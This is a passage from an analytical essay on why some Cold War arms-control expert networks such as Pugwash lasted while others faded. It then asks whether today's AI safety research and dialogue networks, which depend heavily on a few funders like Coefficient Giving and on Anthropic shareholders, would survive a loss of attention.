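Aksartova found that social movements and grassroots groups received only 13.3% of peace grants between 1988 and 1996. Four donors (MacArthur, Ford, Carnegie and the W. Alton Jones Foundation) supplied 68.3% of the money, and they gave such groups a smaller share than other donors did. The big foundations gave most of their grants to elite universities and think tanks, from which they also recruited staff and trustees. She thought they chose these recipients because they wanted people there to see them as legitimate. The grant figures can't show that this was the motive.

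Other critics disagreed about which views the donors favoured. *American Power and Philanthropic Warfare* argues from the left that the big foundations and the American state were so intertwined that treating them as separate is misleading. From the right, Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World* complains that donors were funding a "highly politicized agenda" based on misplaced faith in treaties.

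In 2015, Judith Reppy of Cornell and her colleague Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur to continue funding a project on a world without nuclear weapons, which had begun with Carnegie money. By their account, MacArthur's staff told them to change the focus from disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". Scholars could evidently get funding more easily to study smaller arsenals than to study abolition. Pugwash had made a similar compromise in the 1960s so that governments would listen to it.

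MacArthur became more open to other views at the end. Its final grants included money to challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. MacArthur then gave the job of rethinking deterrence to Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which had worked largely within that theory for years.

Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, defended the donors in Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012). He argued that officials are too busy to develop new policies, and that it was hard to name a big success in arms control that grant-funded researchers had not worked out first. He warned readers that he had a conflict of interest. The Stimson Center had received $2.6 million from foundations in 2008 and 2009. The donors were also more varied than some critics implied. Adams encouraged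 anthropologists and literary scholars to study security and gave money to Daniel Ellsberg, and the third-largest donor in 2008 and 2009 was the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation.

Krepon's reply is persuasive about the ideas donors supported, but not about the ones they turned down. The critics seem to have a good case on abolition.

### Endowments and professorships

Ford gave Harvard another $4 million in 1977, this time as a permanent endowment for a Center for Science and International Affairs. In *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, associate dean Ira Jackson said the centre would no longer need "job shop" studies for the government or "soft" annual grants. A 5% payout would have yielded $200,000 a year. The Belfer family endowed the centre again in 1997, and it now carries their name.

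Cornell's endowment was much smaller. In 1978 Ford offered $500,000 if the university added $250,000. At the same payout rate, the combined sum would have brought in $37,500 a year, enough for perhaps one professor. So Ford also required Cornell to give the programme $30,000 a year from its own funds, rising over time. Cornell agreed but never made these payments. Its president had also promised to look for more endowment, and in 1983 a vice-president drafted a memo suggesting that the university might be "delinquent" on that too. Bundy had left Ford by then, and nobody there made Cornell pay.

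The programme survived anyway and is now the Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies. It still runs the weekly seminar that Ford's first grant supported. It even turned down a chance to seek money from the Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder made his fortune partly in oil. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from the foundation in 2017. Miller thought that if Harvard refused, the money might go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars.

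An endowment can keep a centre open more reliably than it can keep the centre working on a particular subject. Harvard's 1977 plans included energy and science policy, so the centre could move away from nuclear weapons without breaking the endowment's terms. It kept working on them largely because it received more grants, including $20.4 million from MacArthur for Managing the Atom between 1987 and 2021. Permanent professorships have a similar weakness. A professor can train students for 30 years without a grant, but when that person retires, the department may hire someone who studies something else.

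All four American universities that Ford backed in the 1970s still have programmes on international security. Several European peace research institutes with steadier public funding also survived the end of the Cold War. MacArthur's departure most threatened people outside the universities, in civil society groups where Rohlfing expected painful staff cuts and some closures. An analyst at a small think tank may have to leave the field when a grant ends, while a tenured physicist still has a salary and classes to teach.

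## Which features explain why some networks lasted?

A tenured physicist can keep arms control work going at a university through years when few others are interested. Sociologists would call this a small case of abeyance, a state in which a few people keep a movement's members, ideas and contacts together while others drift away. Verta Taylor developed the idea in 1989 from the history of the National Woman's Party, an American group that kept campaigning for women's rights between 1945 and the 1960s, when the press was hostile to feminism.

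Taylor and Crossley (2022), in *Abeyance*, describe a "holding pattern" that links one wave of activism to the next. In Taylor's account, a core group keeps activists in touch, preserves their goals and tactics, and gives them a shared identity. Kaftan (2020) applied this account to the women's movement in Turkey and concluded that nobody can predict when a period of abeyance will end. A group in abeyance therefore has to be able to wait for an unknown length of time.

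The Federation of American Scientists fits the description well. It did little for two decades after 1950, but it survived and so could recover. Physicians for Social Responsibility had no such core after 1963, so the doctors who revived it had little to build on except its name. Pugwash fits less well, because it met more often over the years, including when the public had lost interest.

### Which peace groups died?

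Taylor's idea describes what a surviving core does, but not which groups will have one. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo examined that question in a 1995 study of American peace organisations that shut down between 1988 and 1992, as the Cold War ended.

*American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) draws on a 1988 survey of peace groups. Colwell took eligible groups from a national directory and sent questionnaires to all those with budgets of at least $30,000 and to a random 5% of the rest. Of the 411 groups that replied, 57 had closed or stopped working on peace by 1992. The researchers presumed that another 33 had done so because they could not reach them by post or telephone, which brought the total to 90, or 22%.

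Only 39 of the 272 larger groups disappeared (14%), compared with 51 of the 139 smaller ones (37%). Small groups made up more than nine-tenths of the directory, so the share that disappeared across the whole movement was probably closer to 35%. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, found that 35 of 177 environmental groups (20%) became inactive over seven years.

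Edwards and Marullo found that the groups most likely to die were small, lacked legitimacy with outsiders, or were "adolescent", meaning they had used up the money and enthusiasm they started with. *The Organizational Demography of Japanese Environmentalism* (Johnson, Saito and Nishikido 2009) summarises the same study and adds that local and informal groups died more often. The predictors differed by type of group. Small groups tended to die if they lacked a minimum of structure and resources. National groups did better if they had a broad focus on peace and avoided public ties that could discredit them. Pugwash's leaders were trying to avoid such ties when they broke with Eaton.

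The survey left out research institutes and professional associations, so its results may not apply to the university centres. Most of the groups surveyed were also much smaller and more local than Pugwash.

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, 218 have ceased to exist. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* found that those with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. A later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading reason such organisations end. Pugwash is not an organisation of states, but its participants came from dozens of countries, and the end of the Soviet Union was about as large a shock as it could have faced.

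### Two dialogues run by academies

The US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (Gottstein, 2011) reports that the committee met a matching group from the Soviet Academy eight times between June 1981 and April 1986 to discuss subjects such as weapons in space and the limits of the ABM Treaty. The two sides issued no joint statements, but the Americans kept their government fully informed. The Doty group had done similar work until 1975, and in 1987 Doty went to Munich with the committee's chairman to look for European partners.

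Those partners were hard to find. Eleven European scientists had come to a trial meeting in Washington in June 1986, but the Max Planck Society, the Royal Society and the French Academy of Sciences at first replied that they had no mandate for political questions. Only the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome quickly set up its own committee, on the initiative of its vice-president, the physicist Edoardo Amaldi. It held a conference in June 1988, the first in a series now named after him.

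There were eight Amaldi Conferences in the first eight years and ten in the next fifteen. The case for continuing them was already being discussed in 1990. At the eighteenth, in November 2010, Gottstein, who had attended all but one, asked whether newer bodies had made the conferences obsolete.

### Comparing the networks

The entries below are rough judgements, and several of them changed over time.

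| Network | Fixed costs | Spread of funders | Paid posts | Entry rules | State demand | Adaptable purpose | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists' movement (faded by 1951) | Low | Wide, then mostly dues | Few | Open to scientists | Low after 1946 | Low | Weak |
| Pugwash (since 1957) | Low | One donor, then several | Few; other employers paid most leaders | Invitation | Moderate, from many states | High | Many newcomers, few of them young |
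| Doty group (ended 1975) | Low | Unclear | Unclear | Invitation | High in the 1960s | Low | Little sign of any |
| IPPNW (since 1980, much reduced) | Moderate | Wide, mostly individuals | Some | Open to doctors | High in Moscow in the 1980s | Moderate | Fairly good, through medical students |
| University centres (mostly since the 1970s) | High | A few foundations, plus endowments | Many | Competition for posts | Moderate | High | Strong |

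Only adaptable purpose and renewal separate the three networks that lasted from the two that did not.

### Money and staff

Who pays a network's costs seems to matter more than how low they are. Low costs helped Pugwash through bad years, but the Doty group was also cheap and ended in 1975, while the university centres have to pay professors and have lasted about half a century. A university or an academy of science exists for other reasons, so a network based in one does not have to raise money for its own premises. Such a base is not enough by itself, since Doty worked at Harvard and many of the Federation's exhausted volunteers had university jobs.

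The number of donors is also a poor predictor of how long a network lasts. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists still had at least 15,000 donors when it stopped raising money, while Pugwash began with one. People who give because they are afraid may all stop at about the same time, so thousands of them can be less reliable than a few institutions with different motives. IPPNW gets most of its money from individuals, and it shrank after the Cold War. Pugwash could turn to foundations, foreign academies and host governments, which were less likely to lose interest at the same time.

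Paid staff don't always help a group last. According to Kim, Edwards and Marullo found that among small local peace groups, moderately professional ones folded more often than those run entirely by volunteers. The researchers had expected professional groups to last longer. One possible reason is that a group with one or two employees has to raise money for their salaries every year but cannot afford a fundraiser.

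Evidence from other movements is mixed on whether paid staff help organisations survive. Two studies, one of poor people's organisations and one of women's and ethnic groups, found no significant link. But Rupp and Taylor found that women's organisations with professional staff coped well with the lean years. Pugwash got some of the benefits of paid staff without the cost, because Rotblat and his successors drew their salaries elsewhere.

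### Who could join

A network's entry rules explain how much it grows and shrinks better than they explain whether it survives. Pugwash and the Doty group both chose their participants, but only Pugwash lasted. The Federation and IPPNW were open to almost anyone in their professions, and both still exist. Open networks gain members when people are frightened and lose many of them when the fear fades. Closed networks have fewer members to lose, but they depend on a small circle to choose good successors.

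The freedom of local branches may matter more. Kim describes a study of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign, which found that chapters strongly influenced by head office were more likely to disband than those with more autonomy. Pugwash's national groups largely ran themselves, so one could weaken or collapse without causing the others to do the same.

### New subjects and new people

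An adaptable purpose is more consistently linked to survival than most of the other features. The atomic scientists lost their sense of purpose when international control failed, whereas Pugwash took up regional conflicts and the university centres moved on to nuclear terrorism. IPPNW started a campaign for a treaty after losing most of its following. Edwards and Marullo's finding about national groups is consistent with this pattern. Kraft and Sachse also credit Pugwash's survival partly to its scientists' "commitment and pragmatism" in adding working groups, study groups and symposia to the original conferences.

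A broader agenda did not always help a network grow, and some groups lasted with a narrow one. The Federation took up loyalty investigations and military funding of science around 1950 but stayed small. The National Academy's committee kept to security and arms control, and thirty years after it was founded Gottstein still hoped Europe would copy it. Colwell and Bond also cite Suzanne Staggenborg's comparison of two women's groups in Chicago, in which the one that built a stable, well-funded organisation survived while its goals became narrower.

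It is also hard to tell how much adaptability helped networks last. Any organisation that lasts seventy years will probably have changed what it works on at some point, so adaptability may look important partly because only survivors have had time to show it.

Recruiting young people seems to have had little effect on whether a network survived its first few decades. Pugwash was poor at it and still continued, while the Doty group ended too early for its members' old age to be the obvious cause. A network whose founders are in their forties can go thirty years before it has to replace them.

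### Did Pugwash last because the superpowers wanted it?

A simpler explanation is that the American and Soviet governments allowed Pugwash to continue because they found it useful. The Soviet government could have badly damaged it, since Soviet scientists needed permission to attend. The American government had less control, but its officials could make American scientists and donors nervous. Politicians elsewhere also valued Pugwash. Kraft and Sachse cite, among other examples, a 1984 letter from Helmut Schmidt, the former West German chancellor, attesting to its usefulness.

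The Doty group didn't last as long as Pugwash, which is a problem for the explanation that superpower demand kept networks alive. It was better suited than Pugwash to detailed talks between Americans and Soviets, and Soviet officials came to one of its meetings in 1967. Direct negotiations between the two governments, which began in 1969, could have made the group unnecessary, but they should also have reduced the need for Pugwash, which held more meetings in the late 1970s than it had before the talks began.

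Pugwash drew on more countries than the Doty group, which could not meet without both Americans and Soviets. By the early 1970s, Pugwash had about thirty national groups and discussed many subjects that did not depend on either superpower.

Continued demand from governments also helps to explain why Pugwash outlived the Soviet Union. Russia still had the weapons and the scientists, and the fate of the Soviet weapons complex gave them something urgent to discuss. Demand now came from more governments, too. Pakistan did not want to leave Pugwash to the Indians, and Canada and Norway gave money for meetings or for young people. So Pugwash did not need the Cold War, though it may well need some governments to want it or at least tolerate it.

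Organisations of states offer a loose parallel. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave, but that the departure of a dominant regional power is associated with survival. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. The Soviet collapse was less drastic for Pugwash than a departure would have been, because Russian scientists stayed.

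Scientists can also keep meeting when no government has asked them to. Gottstein and Matz point out that official advisers are often not authorised to answer questions they have not been asked, and that politicians may ignore long-term dangers if addressing them will not help win the next election. A private conference still needs funding, but it can choose its own questions and does not have to show that a minister is listening.

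### Few cases and missing failures

The table has only five networks, but seven features can combine in 128 ways even if each is just present or absent. Many of the features also occur together. A university brings salaries, students and high fixed costs, so we cannot tell from the centres which of these kept arms control research going.

Survivorship bias is also a problem, because lessons drawn from the surviving groups leave out the ones that failed. In Colwell and Bond's survey, for example, median spending among the larger peace groups rose from $85,000 in 1988 to $110,700 in 1992, even though the movement was not thriving and their median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, and some of the poorer groups had probably closed and dropped out of the figures. The original sample had the same weakness, because 27 of the 838 groups selected were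 defunct or unreachable before they could answer.

Scholars have made the problem worse by choosing memorable cases. Johnson and colleagues describe researchers who tried to count every local environmental group in two parts of the United States and were surprised to find very few concerned with environmental justice. Earlier writers had picked the interesting groups to study. Pugwash has a Nobel Prize and large archives, whereas a study group that gave up after two meetings in 1958 may have left no records. According to *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014), recent discussions of how movements end have rested on little systematic research.

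More research on failures could change these conclusions. Pam Solo, who worked for the American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, blamed its failure to last partly on power struggles and poor internal communication. The table has no column for either, and both would be hard to detect from outside.

Finally, an organisation can outlive its usefulness. The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning, and that the rest were dead or "zombies". Counting meetings would not reliably distinguish the zombies from the functioning organisations. An early end does not always mean failure, either. The Doty group closed three years after the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty, and it may have lasted about as long as it needed to.

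## What do AI safety expert networks rest on today?

The AI safety network relies mostly on people who work on AI safety full-time, whereas Pugwash relied on people with jobs elsewhere. A single funder probably supports about half of the full-time AI safety jobs outside the big AI companies.

People in AI safety study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Some do technical work, such as training models to follow their users' intentions, studying how they work internally, or testing them for dangerous abilities. Others work on laws, standards and international agreements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams that work on their own models. University groups and non-profits such as Redwood Research do similar research outside these companies. Governments have set up institutes to test new models, and some researchers work independently on small grants.

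### Counting the people

The most complete count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* summarises it as about 600 full-time technical staff at 68 organisations and about 500 people working on governance and policy. The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

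The same person had counted about 400 people in 2022, so the total grew by roughly 40% a year, although some of that growth may be due to the later list being more complete. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026.

The count has errors in both directions. It listed 10 technical staff at a Berkeley centre, where a researcher put the number at 18. It also listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though perhaps only a quarter of them worked on the risks in question.

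The 2025 count probably missed most of the companies' safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how many people at the leading companies work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as 373 out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 count had found 25. Much of the gap must come from different definitions of safety work.

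A lot of safety research also happens outside the dedicated organisations. AI safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3% at the two of them held by mid-2026. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, so the shares are approximate, but the growth is too large to be explained by classification errors.

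### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and many are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
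| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not stated | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total and should supply 54% in 2026. The 72% may be a little high, because $85 million of Coefficient's $409 million came from a fund that also supports other work on global catastrophes. Without that fund, Coefficient's share was 67%.

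The fall to 54% is uncertain because it depends on $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Some of the other funders also draw on Moskovitz's fortune. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn is paying the rest.

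Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone for technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In 2025, philanthropic spending on AI safety was already more than three times what American foundations gave to prevent war in 1984, adjusted for inflation.

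Companies do not publish comparable budgets. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated them by multiplying the size of each safety team by about twice the typical salary, to cover overheads. This gave a total of $32 million a year for four companies, but assumed that no team had more than 40 people. The estimate used $400,000 to $600,000 per person for the largest companies. At that rate, Olson's figure of 373 people implies a cost of $150 million to $220 million a year. The true figure is probably higher, since salaries have risen and safety researchers at these companies use a lot of computing power.

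Public money is harder to add up. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI institute. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. Some of what looks like government support therefore comes from the same few private sources. Total worldwide spending on AI safety was probably around $800 million in 2025.

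### If Coefficient left

The 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how many posts depend on Coefficient:

1. The count found about 1,110 posts. Around 110 were at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which leaves 1,000.
2. About 135 of those were in British, American and European Union government bodies, which leaves 865.
3. If philanthropy paid for all 865 and Coefficient supplied 72% of the money, it supported about 620 posts, or 62% of those outside the companies.
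4. About 180 of the 865 were in universities. If the universities kept all of them, the number at risk would fall to about 490, or 49%.

With Coefficient's expected 2026 share of 54%, the same steps give between 37% and 47%. About half is a reasonable summary. The estimate is crude because some of the money buys computing power instead of paying salaries, and a few of the organisations are start-ups with investors. It also leaves out the many academics who write about safety without belonging to a safety organisation, most of whom would keep their jobs.

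An organisation with several funders can also depend heavily on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the commitments that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, had received in 2025 and named five principal supporters. But Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a September 2025 grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years. If the announcement counted the whole grant, the other funders supplied only a small part of the total.

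If Coefficient withdrew, grantees with multi-year funding would have time to look for other donors or shrink gradually. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. But few donors could replace that much money. MacArthur had been supplying about a third of private funding in the nuclear field when it left, and its exit caused acute difficulties.

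Coefficient has been trying to make its income less dependent on one couple. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than twice the previous year's amount, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That figure covers all its causes, including global health, and was at most a fifth of what it gave away.

### Anthropic's shareholders

New donors may soon make Coefficient much less important. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the pledges are not legally binding, according to the company's filing. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

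Two other sources are more definite. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company matches their gifts, in some cases three to one. Together these were worth about $144 billion that day, not counting the founders.

If the holders paid out 5% of this a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $720 million annually, more than all the philanthropic funders in the table gave in 2025. There is no guarantee that they will. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare are hoping for a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in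 the article that few technology executives have ever managed to give away their whole fortune.

The money would also make the network depend on how well one company does. A fall in the share price had reduced its value from about $156 billion to $144 billion in four days. A crash in AI stocks could cut company budgets, employees' gifts and the Public Benefit Fund at the same time.

Researchers whose funding comes from Anthropic shares may also find it awkward to criticise Anthropic, or to argue for laws that would hurt it. Some funders already worry about this. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. When Coefficient itself invests in an AI company, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend.

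### Fellowships, courses and student groups

Most new researchers come in through fellowships, which usually last a few months and pair them with an experienced mentor. One of the best known, MATS, has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* It accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025.

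Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of jobs counted in the whole field in 2025. The field would have to keep growing very fast to employ most of them.

So far, most AI safety fellows seem to stay in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them for non-profits. He estimated that 4.5% had taken jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies.

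This is far better evidence than anyone has for Student Pugwash, but it probably overstates the fellowships' success. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and he included some people who were still fellows. Anyone who had left the field had less reason to list the fellowship in a public profile. Most fellows had also finished only recently, during a boom, so the 80% is weak evidence of how many would stay if jobs became scarce.

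Courses are open to more people, but a smaller share of them stay in the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs some of the largest courses. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of those who took BlueDot's 2022 course now work full-time in AI safety. Student groups introduce many people to the subject before they apply for anything, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many members stay in the field.

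Companies recruit from the fellowships too. Anthropic says that more than 40% of the first group in its own fellowship later joined its staff. Some of these people might otherwise have worked for non-profits or universities, though others might not have entered the field.

Recruitment also depends on Coefficient, which gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026, Coefficient transferred its grant programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. If Coefficient withdrew, the field could lose existing posts and much of its supply of new people at the same time.

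The AI safety network has plenty of young people but too few senior ones to supervise them. Organisations struggle to hire experienced researchers, managers and heads of operations, and many want recruits who can already work independently. Pugwash had the opposite problem, with eminent senior members but too few successors.

### The FTX collapse

The network's first big financial shock came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the Future Fund that February. By August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety. Recipients had to return many later grants to the bankruptcy estate or never received them.

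The loss of expected money was much larger. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put it at several hundred million dollars a year across the causes the fund supported. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions. The fund's collapse more than halved Open Philanthropy's forecast of future money for reducing global catastrophic risks.

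In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited the fund's stranded grantees to apply to it under its usual standards. It gave individuals $753,162 to support their career plans and helped some organisations separately. But Open Philanthropy and the fund were the two largest donors, and Open Philanthropy's own assets had also fallen by about half during 2022, largely because of a fall in the share price of Facebook's parent company. It paused new commitments in this area until early 2023.

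The AI safety field still grew, and more than twice as many people worked in it in 2025 as in 2022. The rescue worked because a second large funder was willing to pay, and public interest in AI rose sharply just afterwards, when ChatGPT appeared. The field has since come to rely even more on that funder.

### Closures and changes of name

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after nearly two decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it, and it helped make the dangers of advanced AI an academic subject. Its problems came more from the university than from its donors. The Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Although a university can protect a research group from nervous donors, it can also close a group that people are still willing to fund.

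Many of the institute's people and ideas outlasted it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had already become independent and had about 40 staff in the 2025 count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, founded in 2000, gave up most of its technical research for public advocacy in 2024.

Smaller funders have also come and gone. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, closed in August 2026, and a new fund took its place. The departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Several plan to keep making grants elsewhere.

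Company teams have been less secure than their employers' wealth would suggest. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It broke up the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. That October it disbanded a group that had advised it on whether the company and the world were ready for such systems. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, and OpenAI has since built up the large safety staff that Olson counted. But a company can reorganise its researchers at any time, and those who leave lose access to its models.

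Britain and the United States changed the direction of their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's became the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. In June, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test advanced models. The British institute had about 75 people in the 2025 count, more than any other employer on the list, while the American one had about 10.

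## Would AI safety networks outlast a loss of attention?

The institutes and charities that employ most AI safety researchers have more in common with the university arms control centres than with Pugwash. The nearest counterparts to Pugwash are one report and a few recurring meetings on which experts from rival countries work together. Nearly all of these began after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they have never had to operate without public interest.

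### The dialogues, the report and the assembly

Among AI safety networks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) most resembles early Pugwash. Senior computer scientists from China and the West met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025 (IDAIS, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). Pugwash met at a similar pace, holding five conferences in its first 25 months. At Venice, the scientists asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to support independent research on how to check safety claims (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024).

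The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation, runs the dialogues with local partners. It began as a project under the research non-profit FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It is unclear who pays for the meetings now.

The dialogues also depend heavily on a few famous people and seem to have no rule for replacing them. FAR.AI's list of participants, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows that the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed the Beijing and Venice statements and attended the Shanghai dialogue. Both men were in their mid-seventies when the dialogues began. Rotblat was in his forties when he helped found Pugwash, so Pugwash had far longer to find successors.

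The International AI Safety Report surveys the evidence on what AI can do and how it could cause harm. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

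In 1955, Russell hoped that scientists from hostile blocs could agree on facts their governments disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) resembles what he wanted, but it depends on one government. Britain's technology department publishes it and houses the secretariat, according to its contact details, so Britain presumably pays much of the cost. Britain has already changed the name and priorities of its own AI safety institute.

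The UN now has a scientific panel on AI too. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). This makes some regular assessment more likely to survive, although a British minister looking for savings could argue that the UN's assessment is enough.

The newest of the three is the assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence, and then in Rome. They included more than two dozen laureates, who spent two days in closed meetings with religious leaders, former heads of state and AI researchers, according to OSV News (2026).

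Accounts differ on who convened the laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war. In Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), the physicians' federation says that it and an earlier laureates' assembly started the event and that the Vatican hosted it. Catholic University's *Professor Helps Draft Global Declaration on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) names the Domus Communis Foundation as the organiser and lists the university as one of several sponsors. Pugwash calls itself an "organizing partner" in its own *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). These accounts could all be true, since the event had so many backers.

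The earlier assembly met in Chicago in July 2025. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross proposed it, and the *Bulletin* and Pugwash were among the hosts, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Carnegie's logo on the assembly's website suggests that Carnegie helped pay for the event.

| | Who convenes it | Who pays | How often | Rules for succession |
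|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum and local partners | Unclear | Four meetings from 2023 to July 2025 | None apparent |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain, at the request of governments | Apparently mostly Britain | 2025 and 2026 | None apparent; same chair both times |
| Nobel laureates' assembly | Several organisations; the Vatican hosted in 2026 | Several sponsors | 2025 and 2026 | None in its declaration |

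The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the declaration from the Castel Gandolfo meeting, calls for a treaty to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. It ends with the best-known line of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". But it sets no date for another meeting and creates no committee to arrange one. The 22 scientists who met in 1957 did create such a committee, and it mattered more to Pugwash's survival than anything in their statement.

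The Mainau Declaration against nuclear weapons is a good example of a statement that did not lead to a series of conferences. A group of laureates issued it in 1955, six days after Russell read out the Manifesto. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026) present the new assembly as building on that declaration and on a second one, issued almost seventy years later in 2024.

The assembly could still acquire a permanent committee. The ten organisers of the Chicago meeting included Karen Hallberg of Pugwash, the president of the *Bulletin*, and heads of the arms control centres at Harvard and Stanford. Networks that scientists built between 1945 and the 1970s did much of the organising for a meeting about AI, and might do so again.

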